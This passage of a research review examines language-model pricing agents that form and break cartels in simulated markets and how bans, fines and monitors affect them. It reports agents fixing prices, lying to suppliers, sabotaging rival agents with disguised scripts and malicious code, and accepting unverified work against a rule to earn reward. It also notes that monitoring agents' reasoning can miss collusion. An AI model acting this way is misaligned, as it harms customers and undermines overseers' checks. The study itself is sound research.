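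Messages can help sellers find a price that suits them all, which is hard to find by trial and error. But they don't change what a seller earns by breaking its word. An unenforced agreement can help a cheater, who then knows exactly what price to undercut. Real cartels have the same problem, because courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements. When Sol asked management for a fine, it was seeking the outside enforcement that an illegal cartel normally lacks.

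This may also explain why agreements seemed to work better in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, which had two sellers running on the same model. If demand in their market resembled the standard pricing game, a small price cut won few customers. The vending street had three different models, and a one-cent cut could take every sale. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

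Prices may have stayed above a competitive level after the agreement collapsed. At $2.14, the sellers were still charging 43% more than the drinks cost them. They might have charged that much without ever discussing a price floor, or the failed agreement might have given them a high starting point from which nobody wanted to move far. Andon Labs scores bank balances and does not compare prices with a Nash price, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

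It is also unclear whether Opus 5 made more money by colluding. Its average balance of $11,182 appears on Andon Labs' single-player leaderboard, where there were no rivals to collude with. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) both link that figure to the competition between the three models. In the Arena, according to TechFeed, Sol finished first with about $7,400, Opus had about $7,000 and Kimi about $3,200.

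### Agents that could collude and didn't

The cartels had disappeared by September, when Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no collusion in four Arena games between three newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it every time. Letting rivals communicate is therefore not enough to produce a cartel, even when the agents recognise the opportunity.

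Cartels formed in all six games with Opus 5 and in none of the four with Opus 5.5. The difference is probably not luck, since this split would arise only about once in 200 cases if cartels were equally likely with either model. But the rivals changed too, and Opus 5 had faced one that proposed price floors itself. Four games are also too few to show that Opus 5.5 never colludes.

All three new models still deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that it had paid its previous distributor about a fifth less than it really had. Declining to fix prices seems to be a fairly narrow habit, and it doesn't show that a model will behave well elsewhere in the same business.

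Together, the three September models finished with about $26,600 on average, compared with about $17,600 for the July group. So the sellers that didn't collude earned more, but that may be because they were better at running vending machines.

### Did the agents know it was a game?

The agents could tell that the vending street was not real. Claude World notes that Opus 4.6 wrote about "in-game time" and called the end-of-year message "the simulation". Inc. Russia reports that the researchers acknowledged that the July models could also tell, and that Vending-Bench is more a source of individual observations than a sound basis for ranking models by reliability.

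This awareness could bias the results in either direction. A model that believes it is playing a game may treat breaking a promise as a clever move, much as people treat bluffing in poker. But a model that suspects a safety test may behave better than it would with real money at stake. Without knowing which effect is larger, nobody can use the share of Arena games with cartels to predict how often deployed agents would form them.

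The objection also applies to the simpler experiments. An agent in the pricing game has no suppliers or customers to deal with, so it has at least as much reason to think the market is artificial. Vending-Bench attracts the criticism partly because its agents write so much about what they are doing.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has established that current models can. An agent that can't reliably tell the two apart may behave in a real business as it did in the game. According to Claude World, Andon Labs was more concerned about the shift from training models as helpful assistants to training them by trial and error to achieve goals than about Opus 4.6's conduct in a simulation, which did not particularly alarm the company.

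Petersson's reply is a good reason not to dismiss the cartels, but it doesn't show that the same agents would form them outside the simulation. Researchers could test this more directly by running the same simulated street with and without obvious signs that it is artificial, and checking whether the agents still propose price floors when they give no indication of suspecting a game.

The Arena may also exaggerate how quickly cartels between agents collapse, because of the goal it sets. Сизов describes the mission as making more money than the other models, which is different from making as much as possible. If all three sellers keep to $2.15, each earns $21.67 a day and nobody gets ahead. If Sol proposes the floor and then breaks it, it leads each rival by $64 after one day. An agent trying to finish first has a reason to propose agreements it intends to break, even if a lasting cartel would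 earn it more. Real firms care about their rivals' profits too, but few would give up much of their own to come first.

### Price floors without a message channel

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has reported evidence that agents can agree on a price floor without conversation, so a market operator may not be able to prevent such agreements by blocking messages. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on 13 August 2026, describes experiments in which groups of Claude agents failed to coordinate, colluded and sabotaged one another.

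The sabotage and the price fixing came from different experiments. In the sabotage test, three copies of the same model each had instructions to move a shared piece of software into a different programming language, and none initially knew about the others. According to The Space Lab's *Anthropic Claude AI Agents Started a Turf War and Sabotaged Each Other* (2026), the agents undid each other's work, disabled accounts, stopped rival programs and planted malicious code that seemed to come from another agent. 一水 (2026), in *Anthropic曝光多Agent隐患！放一起乱成一锅粥了*, adds that Claude Opus 4.8 ran a script that kept shutting down its rivals' programs and disguised it as a system health monitor.

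Some agents eventually realised that their instructions were incompatible, removed the malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to step in. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of the conflicts. A company would want this from agents working on the same software. Between competing sellers, the same willingness to settle could end a price war at the customers' expense. Training agents to get along with each other could therefore make collusion more likely.

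In the pricing games, agents coordinated on price floors even after Anthropic removed direct communication. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese digest of the study, attributes this to public signals. A posted price can be such a signal. If a seller raises its price to $2.15 and keeps it there for a few days despite losing some sales, its rivals can infer the floor it wants and accept by matching the price.

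Another explanation is that the agents were similar enough to coordinate without signals. 冷眸 also reports that agents built on the same underlying model tend to make similar decisions, and 一水 links this similarity to how quickly copies of a model can collude. Two copies of Claude that see the same market may both choose $2.15 because they reason the same way. An experiment could separate the explanations by hiding each seller's posted price from the others. Coordination that depends on signals should then break down, while copies that merely think alike should still choose similar prices.

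## Do agents stop colluding when it is forbidden or watched, or do they hide it?

Besides blocking messages, an operator can forbid collusion, watch for it or penalise it. Agents might respond in three ways that are easy to confuse:

- **Disobeying:** the agent colludes although a rule forbids it.
- **Not reporting:** the agent colludes and doesn't tell the overseer, who may never have asked.
- **Concealing:** the agent takes some step to keep the overseer from finding out, such as lying or writing in code.

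An agent may try to collude without hiding it. On Andon Labs' vending street, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol asked management to enforce an illegal price floor. An overseer can catch an agent that breaks rules openly just by asking it, but that doesn't work if the agent lies.

Disobedience also requires some knowledge. An agent that can't tell whether its conduct breaks a rule may break it without deciding to.

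### A written ban on market division

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the market-division experiment of Lin and colleagues with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which makes six pairings. Every pairing played 15 runs under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime:

- **No rules:** the prompt only told each agent to maximise long-run profit.
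- **Written ban:** the prompt also prohibited coordinating output with competitors, specialising in some products while leaving others to rivals, and restricting output to raise prices. It mentioned possible monitoring but set no penalty.
- **Outside enforcement:** a program watched the market, issued warnings and imposed fines.

The five collusion tiers, based on specialisation and concentration, run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

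| | No rules | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 1 (mild) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Runs in tier 2 (moderate) | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Runs in tier 3 (strong) | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Runs in tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban lowered the average tier by 0.08, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so any effect was small. The average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. With 15 runs each, chance could explain much of either change. Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six pairings.

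Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the ban's weak effect to its lack of consequences, since an agent whose goal is profit loses nothing by ignoring it. Another possible explanation is that the agents didn't know they were disobeying it. The ban told each firm to choose the quantities that "maximise YOUR firm's profit based on market conditions". When a firm's products have unequal costs, it does this by making more of the cheaper one, so the notice prohibited specialisation while also requiring some of it, and didn't specify how much was too much. The agents also didn't have the demand formula, so they couldn't calculate whether their output was below the competitive level.

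### How the enforcement system worked

The enforcement program used fixed thresholds and no language model. It worked like this:

1. It checked the public record of quantities for four patterns: sudden changes in step, quantities that stayed too similar, high concentration and specialisation.
2. When it found a probable violation, it gave the firm a warning.
3. If the pattern continued, it took 35% of the firm's profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum fine of $200.
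4. As a last resort, it suspended the firm from the market for several rounds.
5. Two clean rounds in a row earned a credit that reduced later fines.
6. Every round, each firm read a notice giving its own status, its rival's status and advice on recovering, which included making a wider mix of products.

The program never changed a firm's quantities itself. It acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat alone rarely kept agents within the limits. In total, it issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

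The theory behind the system is a simple inequality:

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the program detects and penalises a violation, $S$ is the expected penalty, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. In this market, a full division raises each firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800 per round, a gain of 356. A 35% fine on 1,800 is 630, so division is unprofitable if firms are fined in more than about 57% of rounds. With a fine of 100% of profit, that threshold falls to about 20%.

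The agents probably had less than 356 to lose. Two competing firms together earn about 2,889 per round, so they would take about 28 rounds to earn the 79,829 that the firms earned without rules. The paper's sample notices come from as late as round 25, so the runs lasted at least that long. The firms therefore earned at most about 10% more than they would have by competing, compared with 25% more for a full division. If the runs lasted longer than 28 rounds, the firms earned less than they would have by competing. The paper's much larger "profit excess" of 26.63 seems to compare a whole run's profit with the Nash profit of a single round. Fines may have worked so well partly because the agents gave up little by stopping.

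The comparison also can't show that the fines caused the difference, because firms under enforcement, unlike those under the written ban, got regular notices telling them to diversify. A regime with the notices but no fines would separate the two effects.

Another problem is that the tiers measure two of the patterns that the program penalised. If each firm made 30 units of both products, the price would rise from 63.3 to 70 and each firm would earn 1,500 instead of 1,444, but the market would be classed as tier 0. The program might still detect that the quantities were too similar. The lower total profit under enforcement suggests that agents didn't often switch to this kind of cartel, although the fines may account for some of the drop.

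Fines had much less effect in a pricing game described in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), where a language model acted as a "Warden" and fined the firms. Collusion changed little, and with some prompts it didn't fall at all. The fines were generally a few percent of profit. In the standard pricing game, about a third of a firm's profit at the monopoly price comes from colluding, so such small fines would leave most of that gain in place.

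### A warning, hidden damages and a third seller

Garra tested three measures in the pricing game with DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, using the profit and undercutting prompts of Fish and colleagues:

- **Warning:** two added sentences told the agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices "may trigger intervention or penalties".
- **Hidden damages:** a formula reduced the profit that an agent saw after long periods of high prices. Nobody told the agents about it.
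- **Third seller:** a simple program joined the market and charged a random price close to 1.47, the Nash price for two firms.

Each measure was run seven times with each prompt. The price index is in brackets. When a third seller was added, the index uses an adjusted Nash price of 1.39 and an adjusted most profitable joint price of 1.56, because another competitor lowers both.

| | Profit prompt: average price | Runs above Nash | Undercutting prompt: average price | Runs above Nash |
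|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 1.730 (0.57) | 7 of 7 | 1.398 (−0.17) | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 (0.24) | 6 of 7 | 1.453 (−0.04) | 4 of 7 |
| Hidden damages | 1.508 (0.08) | 3 of 7 | 1.432 (−0.09) | 2 of 7 |
| Third seller | 1.325 (−0.37) | 0 of 7 | 1.290 (−0.57) | 0 of 7 |

Under the profit prompt, profits fell along with prices. If both firms had charged the average price throughout, they would have captured about 78% of a full cartel's extra profit with no measure, 38% with the warning, and 13% with hidden damages, before subtracting the damages.

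The warning therefore had a larger effect here than the written ban had in the market-division experiment, although the warning was shorter and no real penalty followed. But the experiment used one model and seven runs per group, so the size of the effect and the ranking of the measures are both uncertain. The agents that kept prices above the Nash level weren't necessarily defying the regulator, since they too had no demand formula.

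The damages formula works as follows. Each round, the firm's overcharge is the part of its price above Nash, multiplied by its sales. The formula adds 15% of this to a running total, which otherwise shrinks by 10% per round. It then multiplies the total by a detection probability, which rises when the average price index of the last 25 rounds goes above 0.2 (and briefly when prices jump), and subtracts the result from the firm's profit. If both firms charge the same price for a long time, the profits in the standard market are:

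| Price index | Profit before damages | Damages | Profit after damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Nash) | 22.3 | 0 | 22.3 |
| 0.2 | 25.9 | 0.1 | 25.8 |
| 0.4 | 29.1 | 2.2 | 26.9 |
| 1 (monopoly) | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

Charging the full monopoly price becomes less profitable than competing, but two firms could still collude moderately, keeping the index at 0.4, and earn about a fifth more than at Nash. With the profit prompt, the agents ended at 0.08, so they colluded much less than they profitably could have. They may have reacted to falling profits without finding the best remaining price, though more capable agents might find it.

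The measures also had side effects. With the third seller, prices were below the competitive benchmark under both prompts. Customers gain from this at first, but Garra cautions that such low prices may reflect excessive pressure on the firms and are not necessarily a good target for a regulator. Under the undercutting prompt, prices were slightly higher after the warning, though with seven runs this may be chance.

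The agents' written plans also changed after the warning. Some mentioned antitrust compliance, which might have reassured an overseer who read only the plans, but prices in most runs stayed above the Nash price.

Garra also reports that the number of sentences agents wrote about price wars fell from 1,610 with no measure to 503 with the warning, 670 with hidden damages and 160 with the third seller. But the 1,610 appears to come from all 42 runs of the earlier replication, while each measure had 14 runs. If so, the counts per run are about 38, 36, 48 and 11 respectively, and only the third seller reduced the number much.

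Garra searched the plans of agents in the hidden-damages condition for words such as "penalty" and "regulat" and found no clear sign that they had noticed the regulator. Because these agents had no rule to disobey and knew of no overseer to hide from, their lower prices show a response to profit rather than obedience.

### A rule that the agents could not satisfy

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) offer much clearer evidence that agents knowingly disobey in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Their experiment is a joint task rather than a market, and the two agents check each other's work.

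The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita describes the design. Pairs of agents worked through sequences of ten tasks, such as testing Python code or querying a database. After each task, they exchanged messages and then accepted or rejected each other's work. They earned points for correct verdicts. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after checking its partner's complete log, the raw record of its work. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters, and messages were limited to 200 characters each and 1,000 characters in total per task. The agents could never send a complete log, so the rules required them to reject everything.

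They solved 85 to 94% of the tasks correctly, which made rejecting expensive. Suppose that 90% of the work is correct. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, reprints the instructions, under which an agent gets 10 points if its verdict on its partner is right and another 10 if its partner's verdict on it is right. Its expected points are then:

| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
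| Agent accepts | 18 | 10 |
| Agent rejects | 10 | 2 |

According to Rzeczpospolita, pairs colluded, meaning that both agents accepted without the complete log, in 94% of sequences across ten models. Both accepted in 66% of all rounds. The pairs reached this point in three ways:

- **By open agreement.** Gemini-3.7-Flash agents did this in 90% of attempts, agreeing in the chat that both would accept because the log wouldn't fit.
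- **By imitation.** One agent accepted and received the reward, and its partner then relaxed its own standard. This was typical of GPT-5.6-Luna (62.5%).
- **Silently.** Both agents separately decided to ignore the rule, as Claude Opus 4.6 agents did in 68% of cases.

One agent based on Qwen-3.8-27B wrote that the condition for accepting had not been met and that it should reject. It then decided that the instruction was only a guideline and accepted anyway to get the reward.

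The 94% is weak evidence of how often agents would form cartels, because the incentives are different. In the table, accepting earns an agent 8 more points whatever its partner does, so neither agent is tempted to defect, while a cartel member always is. The agents also couldn't get any correct work approved without breaking the rule, and many people would relax such a rule too. Relaxing it is still dangerous, because a check that always ends in approval no longer catches faulty work.

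The agents also did not collude simply to earn points. When the researchers rewarded acceptance itself instead of correct verdicts, Gemini-3.7-Flash's collusion rate fell from 72% to zero. Rzeczpospolita interprets this to mean that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify doing so as serving accuracy.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

An operator who discovers such an arrangement could remove the reward, punish the agents or replace one of them. Cahyono tested all three with GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Pairs played the joint task until both agents had twice accepted without the log. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and continued it several times, with one change each time. There were 15 histories per model, and most continuations lasted four or five rounds. The table gives the share of those rounds in which both agents accepted.

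| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
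| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded. The reward was therefore needed to start the collusion but not to keep it going. It made no difference whether a pair had begun with an open agreement.

The failure of the penalty is less surprising than it looks. If each agent pays 10 points for its own improper acceptance, the expected points become:

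| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts | 8 | 0 |
| Agent rejects | 10 | 2 |

Each agent now does better by rejecting, but the pair still does better if both accept. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like a cartel. By the grim-trigger formula, a discount factor of 0.25 would be enough to keep both accepting. A larger penalty would have better tested whether punishment works. The audit message named the violation and clearly affected GPT-6-Luna, so some models may respond more to being told what they did wrong than to losing points.

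Replacing one agent in a colluding pair broke up the collusion, but the remaining agent kept accepting unverified work. After the reward stopped, it did so in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of its verdicts, while the new agent never did. When the reward continued, the new agent soon learned to accept unverified work too. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one new agent colluded again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Using a different model for the new agent did not prevent this.

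The collusion depended on the agents' memory. Every model stopped colluding when Cahyono wiped both agents' memories, but only GPT-6-Luna stopped when he deleted just the old chat. DeepSeek agents kept colluding almost every time, no matter which single part of their memory he removed.

The rule worked immediately once Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs fitted. Cahyono also planted faults in one agent's work, and agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models. Agents trying to protect each other would have let the faults through. These agents had apparently come to believe that a summary was enough evidence, and they dropped that belief once they could follow the rule.

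Only part of this is likely to carry over to markets, where there is usually no broken rule to repair. Cahyono tried the same method in the standard pricing game with GPT-6-Luna. Three of five markets reached cartel-like prices, and both firms then stayed in that price range in all 30 following rounds. After Cahyono replaced one firm, they did so in only 9 of 30. But the new firms opened with prices above the monopoly level, so the replacement ended the pattern by raising prices. In a trial of the double auction, none of Cahyono's changes moved prices. Results varied even within the joint task. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped nearly ended the collusion.

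### Evidence of concealment

None of these results involves an agent hiding anything. The enforcement program in the market-division experiment read quantities that were already public, Garra's agents had nobody to report to, and the agents in the joint task often gave their reasons openly.

Agrawal and colleagues found that oversight reduced collusion in the double auctions, but this alone doesn't show that agents hid any of it. Outside markets, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, offered agents secret tools for colluding in two games, a bluffing contest and a resource-sharing problem. The agents used the tools even though the descriptions called them unfair and harmful to others. They were willing to collude in secret, but because the experimenters supplied the tools, the result doesn't show that agents would find ways to hide collusion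 on their own. Other research has shown that language models can pass information to each other in ordinary-looking text, but pricing agents might not do so without being asked.

An overseer can also miss collusion that agents aren't hiding. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring pricing agents' written reasoning cannot detect their collusion, even when that reasoning is faithful to what they do.

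The most direct test of lying is a small experiment by Cahyono with GPT-6-Luna. After each round of the joint task, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log. The true answer was always no, and giving it cost the partner 10 points, so two agents that covered for each other would both have kept their points. The colluding agents had broken the rule by accepting 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, but all 60 of their answers to the auditor were true.

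This test covers one model and ten histories, and the agents had little reason to lie, since a true answer harmed only the partner. An agent whose own profit depended on the answer might behave differently. Researchers could run the same test in a pricing game by asking each seller whether it had agreed on a price with a rival, and fining that seller for saying yes.

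## How far do the results depend on the model, the prompt and the mix of rivals?

Most of the markets so far contained copies of one model with the same instructions and the same information. Competing shops buy software from different vendors, give it different goals and see different data. If high prices depend on sellers being this similar, they may be rare outside the laboratory.

### Patience and data

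Keppo and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the standard pricing game. Their agents ran on an open model with 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained to reason like its larger model R1. The prompts gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient agents a discount factor of 0, under which only the current round's profit counted.

Agents normally saw up to 100 rounds of history, including the rival's prices. In the unequal-data condition, one agent saw only its own prices, sales and profits. A run ended when the two agents' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Each condition had ten runs.

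| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Rise over the Nash price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 195 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.73 |
| Two impatient | 159 | 1.47 | about 0% | 0.00 |
| One patient, one impatient | 141 | 1.62 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Two patient, unequal data | 151 | 1.58 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Two patient, large and small model | 458 | 1.78 | 21% | 0.67 |
| One patient, one Q-learning program (frozen) | never | 1.51 | 2% | 0.07 |
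| One patient, one Q-learning program (still learning) | never | 1.58 | 8% | 0.24 |

Keppo and colleagues' model predicts that one impatient seller makes high prices harder to sustain, and the third row matches this. In one typical run, the patient seller gave up on the highest prices and settled at about 1.65, with its impatient rival at about 1.60.

Impatience lowered prices, but there is no sign that pairing a patient seller with an impatient one lowered them further. The mixed pair's price was 1.62, almost exactly the midpoint between the prices of the two matched pairs (1.64). Replacing one patient seller with an impatient one therefore lowered the price about half as much as replacing both. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that differences between sellers make collusion fragile.

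The unequal-data result also fits the model, in which a seller can't threaten to punish price cuts that it can't see. In a typical run, the seller without data kept its price at 1.60 throughout. Its rival tested a higher price, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55. The demand formula puts the most profitable single-round reply to a fixed price of 1.60 at about 1.53, so the better-informed seller may simply have noticed that its rival's price never changed and taken advantage of it.

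Keppo and colleagues did not test two sellers who both lacked data, so their experiment can't separate the effect of unequal information from that of missing information. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) come closer in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. They started with agents much like those in the original GPT-4 experiment and changed one feature at a time, with five runs per version. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the round-by-round history with a summary lowered prices more than any other single change. Prices stayed high when the agent chose from 21 fixed prices or gave a probability for each. Results varied widely between runs, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

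The agents' notes changed in the same way. With full histories and visible rival prices, 96–99% of the notes discussed the rival. With summaries and hidden rival prices, only 3–6% discussed the rival, and the agents wrote mostly about which of their own prices had earned money.

Bichler and colleagues also ran markets with identical products, in which the cheaper seller takes every customer. Agents that saw everything and set a new price each round kept prices above the competitive level. Agents that worked from summaries and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 or 50 rounds ended close to the competitive level. A regulator who examined only the model and the prompt could miss a large part of what determines the price.

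### Rivals that are not language models

Keppo and colleagues first trained two Q-learning programs against each other until their strategies stopped changing, then paired one of them with a patient language-model agent. The agent tried to steady the market at prices such as 1.59, but the program kept jumping between prices, and the agent eventually followed it to lower prices. Keppo and colleagues say that a Q-learning program can't interpret the agent's signals, and they suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithms.

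The 2% and 8% are not quite comparable with the other rises because, when prices never settled, Keppo and colleagues reported the lower of the two prices in round 1,000, not their average. The Q-learning program itself may also explain why these rises were small, whoever it plays against. Calvano and colleagues found that such programs at first lost most of their extra profit when they met a new opponent, even though that opponent was also a Q-learning program.

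Other mixes of rivals can produce very high prices. Bichler and colleagues paired a language-model agent with a simple rule that raised its price one step after a round with a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. From round 3, the agent matched the rule's price. Both then made a sale every round, so the rule kept raising its price and the agent kept following. Both prices reached the maximum allowed in round 21 and stayed there. This was a single run, but it shows that two sellers don't need similar software to keep prices high.

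A better-informed rival had the opposite effect. One learning program used the agent's posted prices to work out what each of its own possible prices would have earned. It priced a step or two below the agent and earned 71% of the joint profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds the agent gave up its high price, and both prices fell close to the competitive level. The outcome of these pairings depended on whether the rival followed a high price or exploited it.

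Pairing a large language model with a small one barely lowered prices, but prices took more than twice as long to settle. Keppo and colleagues, who used a 14-billion-parameter model for the small agent, describe the large agent as a leader that the small one learned to follow. In their example run, the large agent led by keeping its price steadier, changing it 48 times in the first 344 rounds, compared with 83 times for the small agent. Once the small agent had committed to a price between 1.80 and 1.85, the large one undercut it at 1.75.

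### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. They compared every price with 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers join, while the monopoly price rises because there are more products to choose from. In the last three columns below, each market has its own benchmarks, calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Price | Rise over 1.47 | Nash and monopoly price for this many sellers | Rise over that Nash price | Price index |
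|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 and 1.92 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 and 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 and 2.05 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | never | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 and 2.10 | 15% | 0.26 |

With the right benchmark, four sellers kept prices the same percentage above the competitive level as two did, and five kept them 15% above it, which is hard to call competitive. The price index still falls sharply with more than three sellers, so the general finding holds, but in a weaker form.

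Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price of 2.00 on average. That is also the roundest number in the range, and one agent justified it by saying that it "aligns with competitors' pricing strategies". This sounds more like settling on an obvious number than calculating the best one.

Keppo and colleagues attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. The agents' stated reasons became more cautious with four sellers and openly defensive with five. But settling also took longer partly because the criterion is harder to meet with more sellers. Five sellers form ten pairs, and all ten had to stay within 5% for 100 rounds, so one seller moving out of that range was enough to restart the count.

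### Four models in one market

Lee held the number of sellers at four and varied which models ran them. He used a cheap model from each of four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The prompt was a shortened version of the profit prompt from the GPT-4 experiment. Agents saw the last 20 rounds and could leave themselves a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each.

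Each of the eleven mixes had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table covers the last 50 rounds of each run. Lee counts a run as near monopoly if the profit index is at least 0.6, and as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those 50 rounds.

| Market | Average price | Profit index | Runs near monopoly | Runs settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 17 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 16 | 19 |
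| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 5 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 4 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 19 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 5 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 6 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 6 | 3 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.11 | 4 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 3 | 5 |

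The GPT market had the highest price and the lowest profit. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted to about 3, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, and in two they fell below cost. The agents planned to stay near the other sellers' prices and did not calculate profit, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. Customers were worse off than under a cartel, but the sellers had not coordinated to their own benefit.

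The Gemini average also obscures four runs in which the market stayed at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini agent opened. Each seller in those runs earned less than half the profit it would have made under competition, but the agents described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the Nash price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half ended between 1.6 and 2.2.

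These figures cover only four small models, so they don't show how the companies' models rank in general. GPT-5 nano's drift, for example, is weak evidence about GPT-5.2.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The profit index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' earlier market-division experiment, pairs from different developers also scored about as high as matched pairs. Lee argues that the average combines opposite effects. Gemini and DeepSeek reached 0.73 together, compared with an average of 0.48 for the two models in single-model markets, while Claude and DeepSeek reached 0.33 together, compared with 0.52.

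Lee attributes the differences between mixes to their opening prices. Every Claude agent opened at 2.50, half a dollar below Gemini. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude agents almost stopped changing them, so a market that started higher tended to stop higher. This explanation fits the data, but the evidence for the effect of each mix is weak. None of the seven mixing effects is significant in Lee's main test after he corrects for testing seven effects. In the markets with Gemini and GPT, the profit index was 0.05 on the first day of testing and 0.65 on the second. The drop in the market with one of each model is the best supported effect, since it appeared on both days and was significant in a second test after correction.

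The effect on stability is much clearer. Of the markets without GPT agents, 102 of 120 settled, compared with 11 of 100 with them.

### The seller that leads earns less

In the markets with two models, DeepSeek agents earned more than Claude agents, Claude agents earned more than Gemini agents, and all three earned more than GPT agents. Gemini agents did the most to keep prices up but ranked third in earnings. In their markets with DeepSeek agents, they charged 1.85 on average, while the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79. The lower price gave the DeepSeek agents a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini agents.

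Economists call this pattern price leadership. A leader holds a high price, and its followers charge slightly less and sell more. It lasted here because Gemini agents rarely responded to being undercut. After round 30, they lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time. Similarly, in the GPT-4 experiment with mixed prompts, the agent with the undercutting prompt earned more than its higher-priced rival.

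Lee says the same order held in the market with one of each model, but in his figures for that market Claude is first (0.16) and DeepSeek second (0.12), so the order at the top is less firm than he suggests.

Leaders still earned more than they would have with no leader. If all four sellers use DeepSeek, each has an index of 0.24. If two of them switch to Gemini, those two rise to 0.59 and the others to 0.87. But if all four use Gemini, two can raise their index from 0.72 to 0.87 by switching to DeepSeek. Firms that chose their software by profit might therefore end up as a mix of leaders and followers, with high prices. Lee instead draws a lesson about liability, that an authority looking for the firm that raised the price will find one that gained less than its followers.

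### Do the two studies conflict?

Two studies of markets with four sellers seem to conflict mostly because they measure the result differently. Keppo and colleagues report that sellers raised prices by only 11%, while Lee's markets of four Claude or four Gemini agents came close to monopoly profit. If all four of Keppo and colleagues' sellers charged their average price of 1.63, their profit index would be about 0.57, which is between Lee's Gemini market (0.72) and his DeepSeek market (0.24).

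Keppo and colleagues kept the model fixed and added sellers, but Lee ran no markets with only two sellers. His results therefore can't show whether adding a third and fourth makes collusion harder. Claude agents may well keep prices even closer to the monopoly level when only two compete.

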